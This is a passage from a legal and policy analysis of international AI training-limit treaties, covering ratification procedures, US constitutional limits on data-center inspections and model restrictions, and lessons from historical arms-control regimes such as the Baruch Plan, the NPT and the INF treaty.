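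Governments can also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles to private companies directly or address the risks through other measures. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The EU declared that it would apply the principles mainly through its existing AI Act. An American president could similarly claim that current law already meets the treaty's requirements and accept the treaty without a Senate vote. That would probably provoke the same fight as the counterfeiting agreement, and the United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act to support that claim.

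McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argued that the United States would be foolish to accept formally binding limits on its AI industry, because illiberal governments would stay out or cheat. They were right about governments staying out, since neither China nor Russia has signed this treaty. But the text they quote requires each party to "adopt or maintain" appropriate measures, which leaves so much discretion that the treaty would hardly constrain a government. Their complaint that nobody agrees on what makes AI "safe" or "fair" is stronger, because later interpretation can expand a vague duty, although no international court has automatic power to interpret this treaty.

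Even on these mild terms, ratification has been slow. The EU took twenty months to ratify the treaty after signing it. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only toward the total of five.

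No EU country has signed separately, so those three will probably come from the 15 other Council of Europe members that have signed, including Britain and San Marino. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could bring the treaty into force by themselves. It would take effect at the start of the month following a three-month wait, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

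### Constitutional procedure elsewhere

Germany's constitution lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to an international organization by ordinary statute, a clearer permission than anything in the American constitution. The Federal Constitutional Court limits these transfers. In its 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, it held that parliament must keep substantial responsibilities of its own and cannot give away the constitution's core. Some EU-related transfers also need a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In 2020 the court struck down Germany's approval of a European patent court because only about 35 members of the Bundestag had voted for it. Parliament approved it again later that year with the necessary majority. An AI agency with power over German companies could well face a similar challenge.

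In France the Constitutional Council can examine a treaty before ratification, and if it finds a conflict, France must amend its constitution or stay out of the treaty. In January 1999 the council found that the treaty creating the International Criminal Court conflicted with the constitution because it denied the president immunity, allowed the prosecution of people whom French law had amnestied, and let the prosecutor investigate on French soil without French authorities present. Parliament amended the constitution that summer, and France ratified the treaty in 2000. The last objection is the most relevant to AI, because foreign inspectors working alone in a French data center could raise the same problem. Negotiators might avoid the need for an amendment by requiring a French official to accompany the inspectors.

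British ministers have more freedom to ratify a treaty, because Parliament does not have to vote on it. They lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and can ratify it if neither house objects, though the House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly. As in the United States, a treaty does not change British law by itself, so a training cap would need an act of Parliament. Ministers can usually leave a treaty without Parliament's approval too, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that they needed an act before starting to leave the European Union, because withdrawal would remove a source of domestic law and rights that Parliament had created.

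The EU shares power over its internal market with its member states. Where its own laws already cover a subject thoroughly, it alone can make international agreements that would affect those laws. This probably explains why it joined the Council of Europe treaty without its members, who are still bound by it under EU law. A training cap adopted for security reasons would probably require a "mixed" agreement, which the EU and all 27 members would have to ratify, because national security remains each member's responsibility. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signing of one such agreement, on trade with Canada, and several national parliaments had still not ratified it years later. The EU provisionally applied most of that agreement in the meantime, but it can do this only for parts within its own powers, which might not include a security-based training cap.

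## US constitutional limits on inspections, delegated powers and model controls

The Constitution limits what an AI agreement can do inside the United States, however the president approves it. In the 1990s, opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention argued that international inspections would exceed those limits. They lost the vote but changed how the United States carried out the treaty. Most of their arguments would also apply to inspections of data centers.

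The leading case on treaties and rights, *Reid v. Covert* (1957), concerned two women living on American bases abroad. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, in England, and Dorothy Smith killed hers, an Army officer, in Japan. Military courts convicted both of murder without a jury. The government defended the trials by citing agreements in which Britain and Japan had allowed them. The Supreme Court ruled that the military could not try the women, and Justice Hugo Black wrote that "no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power on the Congress" free from constitutional restraints.

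Only three other justices joined Black's opinion, and two more agreed just with the result, but few lawyers now dispute the principle that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The Court has often stated that principle, yet it appears never to have struck down a treaty, according to Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*. The law professor John Yoo complained in *The new sovereignty and the old constitution* that the justices had arguably stretched the law in many cases to avoid doing so.

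As in the Medellín case, the United States would still be in breach of a promise that its own courts would not enforce, so negotiators need to write the constitutional limits into the agreement.

### Searches of private companies

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant from a judge to search private property without the owner's consent. *Arms Control Inspection* (Koplow, 1988) examined what this meant for arms control, soon after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to scrap a class of nuclear missiles and inspect each other's sites. Koplow concluded that the United States could accept many methods of verification, but that some would require a warrant and others would be unconstitutional even with one. He urged negotiators to consult the Fourth Amendment before they settled on inspection procedures. *Back to the Future and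 Up to the Sky* (Koplow, 1991) similarly concluded that the Constitution allowed inspection flights within certain limits.

The Chemical Weapons Convention raised the issue on a much larger scale because it covers ordinary private companies. Yoo told a Senate subcommittee that about 10,000 American sites reportedly produced or used relevant chemicals, in testimony the Federalist Society published as *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997). Inspectors from an international secretariat routinely inspect plants that have declared such chemicals. A member country that suspects cheating can also demand a "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not.

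Critics focused on a bill that would have allowed, but not required, American officials to seek a warrant for these searches. Courts allow some warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries if the law gives owners notice and limits the inspectors' discretion. Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the Cato Institute, considered this exception "pernicious to the core" and thought the convention's inspections would not meet even its conditions. But he also thought that if American judges could refuse a search, other countries' judges could too, and the treaty would no longer catch cheats.

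Edward Tanzman, who supported the convention, had suggested that Congress bar courts from stopping inspections but let companies sue for damages afterwards. Pilon objected that this would let the government violate a right as long as it paid damages, and asked whether Tanzman would treat free speech the same way.

The Clinton administration's answer, in the Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), relied on consent and warrants. Officials expected most owners to consent because the chemical industry supported the treaty. If the owner of a declared plant refused, the government would seek an administrative warrant and would have to show only that it had chosen the site under reasonable, neutral standards. An undeclared site might require a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

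Sometimes the evidence would be too weak for a criminal warrant, and the search could not go ahead. The Justice Department argued that the United States would still comply with the convention, because a clause in its verification annex lets a government take account of its constitutional obligations on searches and property when it grants access. That clause resolves the legal conflict but weakens verification somewhat, since a country that suspected cheating might never see inside the building.

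The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. The convention bans reservations, so the U.S. Senate (1997) instead attached 28 conditions that bound the president. One states that nothing in the convention requires action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". Another requires a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection that an owner refuses, even at a declared plant, a stricter rule than the Justice Department had thought necessary. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* credits Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms with forcing the administration to accept the warrant rules, but still describes the treaty as a threat to constitutional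 rights.

Congress put the warrant rules into law in 1998. Under the U.S. Code, an owner can withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then seek a warrant from a judge. An FBI agent accompanies nearly every inspection team. The president can object to individual inspectors, and no court can review the objection. Samples cannot leave the country for analysis.

Congress also let the president refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security. The Constitution did not require this, and any other member of the convention could pass the same law. The convention gives governments no general right to refuse a challenge inspection on security grounds, so a president who used the power could put the United States in breach.

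Pilon's dilemma has proved real for challenge inspections but much less so for routine ones. International inspectors have visited American plants for decades and verified the destruction of the last declared American chemical weapons in 2023. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how an American judge would treat an application for one. An AI agreement would depend more on challenge inspections if developers could hide a large training run at an undeclared site.

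Warrantless inspections would be harder to defend for AI than they were for chemicals. In 1996 four major environmental laws already covered most of the chemical plants concerned, while frontier AI has no comparable body of federal regulation. The Supreme Court has also kept the warrant exception for closely regulated industries narrow. In 2015 it refused to apply the exception to hotels and said it had recognized only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards.

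Data centers raise two further problems that chemical plants mostly don't. The company that owns the building often rents the servers to somebody else, and a landlord generally can't consent to a search of a tenant's space, so officials would also need the consent of the developer renting them. The servers may also hold the email or medical records of people who have nothing to do with training AI, so a warrant would have to confine the search to records that show how much computing a training run used.

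### Foreign inspectors and federal power

Yoo thought the Constitution's Appointments Clause posed a deeper problem for the convention than the Fourth Amendment did. The clause requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint officers of the United States, with the Senate's consent for senior ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is such an officer. Foreign inspectors choose which American sites to search, then examine the records and question the staff. They can enter over an owner's objection only because federal law lets them. Yet no American official appoints or can dismiss them, and voters who disliked their conduct could only demand that the country leave the treaty.

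This is the constitutional version of Kratsios's argument about accountability. It has some force, because courts have treated even minor officials, such as special trial judges in the Tax Court, as officers.

Defenders can reply that the inspectors work for an international organization and hold no federal office. The Justice Department took that general view in a separate 1996 memorandum, concluding that the clause does not apply when Congress gives authority to people outside the federal government. There are also precedents in trade, where panels that include foreign citizens have reviewed American antidumping decisions since 1989 and issued rulings that bind the US government. A federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to such panels in 1997 because the challengers lacked standing, which left the constitutional question open.

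A narrower reply is that the 1998 law gives inspectors little power of their own. They need no federal authority to enter if the owner consents, and an American judge decides whether they may enter if the owner refuses.

Yoo himself proposed most of the remedies. American officials could handle the equipment, take the samples and question the employees while the foreign inspectors watched and advised. The president or the commerce secretary could instead appoint the inspectors as American officers. The Constitution does not require officers to be citizens, though Congress would have to consent if an inspector also worked for a foreign government. Yoo also wanted a judge or an American official to review each site request, with real freedom to reject it. Congress adopted judicial review for cases where an owner refuses an inspection, but it did not require Americans to conduct the search.

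Under the first cure, an American technician would retrieve a data center's computing logs while the foreign team watched. This would probably satisfy the Appointments Clause, but the foreign team would have to trust that the technician was showing it the right logs, which is more a technical problem than a legal one.

International bodies can also change rules after a treaty takes effect. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, decided how much of a pesticide each country could use. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that this decision was not law that American judges could enforce, partly because treating it as law would raise serious doubts about whether Congress can delegate such power to an international body. An international AI agency that lowered a limit on model training would face the same obstacle.

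Congress could deal with that by voting on each change or by telling an American agency to decide whether to adopt it. The U.S. Senate set a milder precedent in 1997, when it required the president to report on any proposed addition to the list of controlled chemicals and consult senators on whether to object. Diplomats also arranged a compromise over an earlier constitutional objection. Governments had proposed an international court for disputes over captured ships in 1907, and William Howard Taft objected that a treaty could not give it the judicial power of the United States.

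### Code, weights and training limits

The First Amendment affects the content of an AI agreement more than its enforcement. Courts have treated some computer code as speech since the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a government license to export his encryption program. A trial judge and an appeals panel sided with him, though the panel did not extend its reasoning to object code, which machines run and people can't readily read. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the opinion is not binding precedent. Other appeals courts have since held that code can be both expressive and functional, and that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

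Mark and Scher (2025) applied these cases to AI in *Governing AI R&D*. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them in languages that people can read. It probably does not protect a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, because they instruct a machine and communicate nothing between people. Scher helped draft the proposed treaty to halt superintelligence, so he has an interest in finding that restrictions are lawful, but the paper identifies several ways the restrictions could fail.

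*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Paradis regards algorithms mostly as instructions, which the government can regulate fairly easily. But he argues that a language model's weights are a compilation of human speech, and that developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose the training data. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, in which the Supreme Court said that curating other people's speech is itself expressive, even when an algorithm does it at enormous scale.

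The legal scholars Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue that weights can't be anyone's expression because no human writes them or can read them. Paradis answers that a digital photograph is also unreadable without software to decode it. The comparison only partly supports him, because decoding a photograph recovers the picture someone took, while a model produces sentences nobody wrote. Still, *NetChoice* gives his view more support than it would have had a few years earlier.

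In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and a court could protect either a chatbot's output or the model's weights without protecting the other.

The result would determine how closely judges examined a training cap. If they saw the cap as a rule about conduct that affected speech only incidentally, the government would need a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and could burden speech no more than necessary. A limit meant to prevent catastrophic accidents would have a good chance of meeting that test. Paradis would instead require a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. A limit based only on the amount of computation would be harder to defend under that standard, because it would stop harmless models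 along with dangerous ones, but Paradis notes that national security laws have sometimes met it.

Requiring a license to release a model would restrain speech in advance if the model's weights are speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing system with enough procedural protection. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court promptly to ban a film. An AI agency could work under similar rules, but thorough safety tests may take longer than those rules allow.

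Bans on publishing research are much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit some AI research, and Mark and Scher acknowledge that a system for classifying AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A judge accepted such an argument in 1979 and temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The government would find it harder to show that one paper on training methods was an immediate threat.

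### Trade secrets and idle chips

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government can take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Property objections therefore mostly concern who pays and how much. Trade secrets count as property, and an AI developer's most valuable secrets may be a few pages of code that an inspector could memorize.

Under the chemical weapons law in the U.S. Code, a company can sue the US government if an international inspector reveals its secrets, and the government can't claim immunity. Once the company produces enough initial evidence of a leak, the government has to disprove it. The company must give a year's notice before suing, and officials use that year to seek redress through diplomacy.

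The United States can then try to recover the money. It must sanction for at least ten years any inspector whose leak made it liable and any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. Foreign governments that knowingly encouraged the leak face at least five years of sanctions, though the president can waive them. American officials who disclose protected information can go to prison for up to five years. The Senate also required the United States to withhold half its annual contribution to the international organization if the organization does not waive a leaker's immunity, until the matter is resolved.

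These rules would deter a careless inspector more than a spy whose government wanted the secret badly enough to accept sanctions. Money also can't restore a developer's lead over a competitor. The law normally excludes research data from inspections, except where the convention requires access. An AI agreement would need to define that exception tightly, because a developer's training code could be both its most important research and the best evidence of what it had trained.

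The law is less settled on whether the government must compensate owners for chips or models taken out of use. It would almost certainly have to pay for chips it physically seized, and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s would cost roughly $3 billion at 2025 prices. It might not have to pay if it only ordered the chips switched off. During the Second World War, federal officials closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the owners were not entitled to compensation because the government had never taken possession of the mines. A developer told to delete a finished model would have a stronger claim, because the mine owners still had their gold when the war ended.

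The verdicts below apply to each provision separately, since an agreement could lose one and keep the rest.

| Objection | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors search a data center without consent or a warrant | Fatal in ordinary circumstances | AI is unlikely to count as a closely regulated industry |
| Inspectors search with a warrant | Curable by drafting | The agreement must excuse a government whose judges refuse |
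| Foreign inspectors exercise federal power | Curable by drafting | American officials would have to approve and conduct the search |
| An international body changes the training limit | Curable by drafting | Congress or an American agency would have to adopt each change |
| A training cap restricts speech | Unresolved | Courts have not settled whether weights are speech |
| A broad ban on publishing AI research | Probably fatal | The government would have to prove an immediate threat |
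| Inspectors leak trade secrets | Curable by drafting | Congress can provide for compensation, though not for a lost lead |
| Owners lose the use of chips or models | Unresolved | Payment may depend on whether officials seize the property |

### When the owner of a data center refuses

Suppose Congress has approved an agreement with China to cap AI training and copied the inspection rules from the chemical weapons law. An international team asks to visit a private data center in Virginia that its owner has declared, as the agreement requires. For simplicity, assume the owner also runs the servers.

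1. **Notice.** Within about six hours, an American agency sends the owner a written notice with the inspectors' names and the reason for choosing the site. The president can object to an inspector or cancel the visit on national security grounds.

2. **Refusal.** The owner says no and gives no reason. This is legal, and the inspectors must wait outside.

3. **The application.** The agency asks a federal judge for an administrative warrant. It submits a sworn statement that the agreement is in force, that the site is subject to routine inspection, and that the secretariat selected it under the agreed procedure. The statement also lists what the team will examine and when. The judge normally hears only from the government.

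4. **Entry.** If those points are in order, the judge must promptly issue the warrant. Willfully keeping the inspectors out is now unlawful, and the U.S. Code lets federal courts order the owner to stop. The team goes in with an FBI agent and examines the records that the warrant covers, while American technicians operate the servers to avoid Yoo's objection.

5. **Afterwards.** If a secret leaks, the owner gives notice, waits a year and sues the US government.

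A warrant is much harder to get if the owner never declared the site and China demands a challenge inspection, claiming that a secret training run is under way. The agency then needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause that someone is breaking the law. Satellite images of cooling equipment and a large electricity bill would show that the building contains many computers, but not that anyone is training a prohibited model. Chinese intelligence agencies may have better evidence, but they would probably not want to reveal to a US court how they got it.

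If the judge refuses the warrant, the inspection does not go ahead. The United States would still be complying with the treaty, provided that negotiators copied the constitutional clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention. But China would not know what is in the building, and Chinese officials could cite the refusal the next time an American team asks to see a data center in China. Even if the judge grants the warrant, the owner could stop the run and delete the logs while the application is pending. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the owner to preserve all records as soon as the notice arrives.

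## Refusals of weapons control regimes on sovereignty grounds

American critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention lost the Senate vote on ratification but got conditions attached to it. In four other cases between 1946 and 2001, a government or legislature rejected the proposed controls: the Soviet Union refused international ownership of atomic energy, India stayed out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the US Senate voted down a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States ended talks on inspecting biological laboratories. Each objector had reasons besides sovereignty, and the lesson for AI depends on which reason was decisive.

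### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on terms that originated in a State Department report. The report's expert consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could police rival national programs, because most of the steps toward a nuclear power station are also steps toward a bomb. They proposed that an international body own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any other plant of that kind would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

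Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen partly to reassure Congress, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, and its staff would have free access to member countries. An AI body with similar powers would go beyond licensing by training the most capable models itself and forbidding anyone else to do so.

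Baruch also wanted swift punishment for offenses such as possessing a bomb or running a dangerous project without a license, and he insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He calculated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. Yet *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, recounts that American officials had firmly supported the veto a year earlier, when governments wrote the UN Charter, because they would not let the UN send American forces into action without US consent.

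The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the control system was working. Baruch said this would happen in stages, but American negotiators never specified which stage would bring disarmament. Truman wrote to him that July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Meanwhile, the Authority would start by surveying the world's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the United States could have given up little, learned what ore the Soviet Union had, and then abandoned the process. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviets had only two cards, their ore and the secrecy of their research, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

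Baruch dismissed objections about sovereignty. He called "narrow sovereignty" "today's phrase for yesterday's isolation". Kratsios would tell the UN nearly the opposite eighty years later. In October 1946 Baruch added that nations enter treaties freely and that the freedom to do so is part of sovereignty, as the judges in the Wimbledon case had held. He could say this comfortably because the United States had the atomic bomb and most of the Commission's members usually voted with it.

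### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days after Baruch's speech with a draft convention that reversed Baruch's order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and a system of control would follow. Each state would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto would stay. Gromyko later said the Council could impose sanctions too, according to Papers Past's *ATOMIC ENERGY*, a press report from that July, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any against itself. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), the American ambassador dismissed the proposal as "thoroughly disingenuous" because it obscured the basic issue of inspection.

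Gromyko said that the inspections Baruch wanted were incompatible with state sovereignty. He called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because the Authority would decide matters that belonged to each state. The Commission's majority tried to address some of these concerns. Its 1947 report included procedures for obtaining warrants from national or international courts and proposed that the treaty, rather than the agency, set the principles for distributing plants among countries. Soviet negotiators would accept periodic inspections of declared plants, but they rejected permanently stationed inspectors and offered almost nothing on hidden sites.

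The Commission adopted its first report, based largely on Baruch's proposals, on December 30, 1946. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that ten members voted in favor and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council sent it back for more work. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority's plan in a nonbinding vote of 40 to 6. The Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb by the time the talks stopped in November 1949.

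### Sovereignty or the American monopoly

The American monopoly explains the Soviet refusal better than sovereignty does. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the monopoly. Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that the objection to inspectors was not absolute. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. He conceded little, since he kept the veto, but he evidently did not consider all foreign inspection unacceptable. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given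 up building the bomb.

Sovereignty still mattered. Wu describes a long-standing Soviet fear of foreign intrusion that the German invasion had made worse. Inspectors would have seen the country's weaknesses as well as its military targets. Even if the United States had destroyed its bombs first, Stalin would have had to let an international body own Soviet uranium and run plants on Soviet soil, and it is hard to imagine him agreeing. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to defeat the plan, including weak support in Washington, where many officials wanted to keep the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army.

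The dispute over the veto was probably the least important, although Baruch gave it more weight than any other issue. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others could have gone to war with or without a Security Council vote, as Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann both argued. American negotiators also failed to explore a 1947 Soviet amendment that would have let the control body decide some matters by majority vote.

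*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how AI researchers use this history, cites the argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. China would see it as unfair, for example, if training were capped just above the level used for the largest American model. Today, however, the positions are partly reversed, because the leading country, the United States, is the one refusing. Baruch's failure is therefore more useful for predicting how China might read an American offer than for explaining why the United States hasn't made one.

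### India and the unequal treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 reserved nuclear weapons for the five countries that had tested them before 1967 and required inspections of every other country that joined. India still calls the treaty discriminatory. It was one of 21 countries that abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, according to *NPT@50* (Kumar, 2020). The treaty also barred other members from making nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes such as excavation. When the United States offered to sell this service, Indian diplomats called it "atomic apartheid".

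In a secret paper from April 1968, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the Indian prime minister's secretary, Haksar (1968), objected that only countries without nuclear weapons would face inspection. He wrote that India, as a sovereign state, had as much right to nuclear weapons as anybody else, though it neither needed nor wanted them. He also raised a strategic concern, that China, a hostile neighbor with the bomb, would not sign.

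Nine days earlier, Ambassador M. A. Husain had written a note to the government about one of India's main public complaints, that the treaty did nothing to stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons. Husain (1968), in *NPT and Security Assurances*, admitted that this position was "purely tactical", since the treaty was about the spread of weapons to new countries. He advised diplomats not to make too much of the Chinese threat, because the nuclear powers might then offer security guarantees and remove India's reason for refusing the treaty. Haksar instructed the delegation to vote for any improvements and then say they did not go far enough, adding that "it is safe to predict that they will not".

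The treaty was unequal, so India's public objection had a real basis. But India would probably have rejected a fairer text too, because its government had already decided not to sign and wanted to keep its options open. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998. domain-b's *Joining nuclear ban treaty out of question, India reiterates at UN meet* reports that Indian diplomats have since said there is "no question" of joining as a non-nuclear state.

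If a government calls an AI training limit discriminatory, negotiators should find out what it wants to remain free to build. Applying the same limit to every country would remove the government's best argument but might not change its decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms kept few countries out, though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it. An AI agreement could similarly work without dozens of countries that have few advanced chips, but fail if one country with many refused to join.

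### The Senate and the test ban

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It needed 67 votes in the Senate, which rejected it on October 13, 1999, with 48 senators in favor and 51 against. Partisanship played a large part. Sixty-two senators had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but Senate leaders could not agree on terms for a delay.

Opponents of the treaty argued that very small explosions might escape detection, and that American laboratories might someday need to test old warheads to be sure they still worked. They objected to giving up that option permanently, which is a sovereignty argument of a sort because it concerns a government's freedom to change its mind. But few of them were mainly worried about foreign inspectors in Nevada, and one of their complaints was that inspections would be too easy to block. An on-site inspection would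 need approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, so critics feared that a violator's allies could prevent one.

The United States nevertheless kept to its own moratorium on nuclear test explosions, begun in 1992, for more than two decades after the vote. The senators who voted no were protecting the freedom to test more than any plan to test. A permanent cap on AI training would meet the same resistance from people who do not object to restraint now. An expiry date might win some of them over, but it would not persuade people who think hidden training runs would go undetected.

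### The biological weapons protocol

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits, long before President Trump offered to verify the convention with AI. By 2001 they had a 218-page compromise text. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, delivered on July 25, the American negotiator Mahley (2001) told them that the United States could not accept the text and that no amendment would make it acceptable.

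He argued mainly that inspections would not catch violators. Chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of recognizable plants, but almost any sizable biology laboratory could turn to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors could visit only a small sample, and most visits would go to the countries with the most biotechnology, which were the least likely to cheat. American officials had considered even the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that those would not produce reliable information either.

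Mahley then objected that the draft could expose secrets. A plant's total capacity can reveal how large a company expects its market to be, and the arrangement of its equipment can reveal why it produces more cheaply than its rivals. The draft let companies shield this information, but he thought they would have to shield so much that they would look guilty, and a competitor or a hostile government could exploit the suspicion. He also feared for the American biodefense program, the largest that any participant had described. Some delegations had added to these worries by asking to delete the protection for commercial information.

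Critics thought the United States was holding the protocol to an impossible standard. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a "huge mistake" based on illogical assessments. According to Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the former American disarmament ambassador James Leonard had told Congress two weeks earlier that the protocol was imperfect but would still make the country safer. But Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argued that the talks would have failed even without the American announcement, because some participants had never wanted a stronger convention. No comparable protocol has replaced the draft, so the United States has not had to reveal its secrets under one, and nobody can check whether countries are complying with the ban.

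### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, is the strongest evidence that rivals can accept inspectors. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The U.S. Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of the banned missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

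Each side sent its own officials to count the other's missiles, watch their destruction and visit listed bases at short notice. For 13 years American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules.

Even then, the limit on access came partly from Washington. American negotiators had demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. When Moscow began to accept this, US intelligence agencies and defense contractors realized what Soviet inspectors might see, and the administration settled for inspections of listed sites only. A complete ban made this easier, because any missile of the banned type was a violation and inspectors did not have to search for a few above a permitted number.

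| Regime | Parties | Same rules for all? | What inspectors would check | Who would inspect | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All countries | Eventually, but the US kept its bombs at first | Mines, plants and hidden sites | An international authority | None over punishment |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nearly all countries | No | Civilian nuclear material in countries without weapons | An international agency | In the Security Council, over enforcement |
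| Test ban, 1996 | Open to all countries | Yes | Suspected test sites | An international team | None; 30 of 51 council members must approve |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | Members of the convention | Yes, though the US had most to show | Laboratories and factories | An international team | None for the US alone |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | Two | Yes | Listed bases and factories | Each other's officials | Each side had to agree to any change |

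The missile treaty gave each government an equal right to inspect, and no third party could reinterpret the rules. Those features surely helped, but one success can't show which of them was necessary. Gorbachev also badly wanted to reduce military spending and tension, and both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly 200 members and an international inspectorate, so a large membership and foreign inspectors don't make agreement impossible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over half a century, so the missile treaty was not a lone exception.

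The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. American officials also complained that the treaty's limits had never applied to China. Its factory and base inspections had expired in 2001. Scher and colleagues, who cite precedents for each article of their AI treaty, caution that a precedent shows a provision can be put into practice but doesn't show that it will work.

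### Where AI differs

The closest AI equivalent would be a US-China agreement on very large training runs, with two main parties and equal duties. The data centers involved are few and hard to hide, which is why *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concentrates on development that needs very large numbers of specialized chips. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that nuclear comparisons inflate expectations and distract from practical rules for particular sectors. Their objection is reasonable for AI in hospitals or banks, but sector rules would do little to govern a training run meant to produce a general-purpose model.

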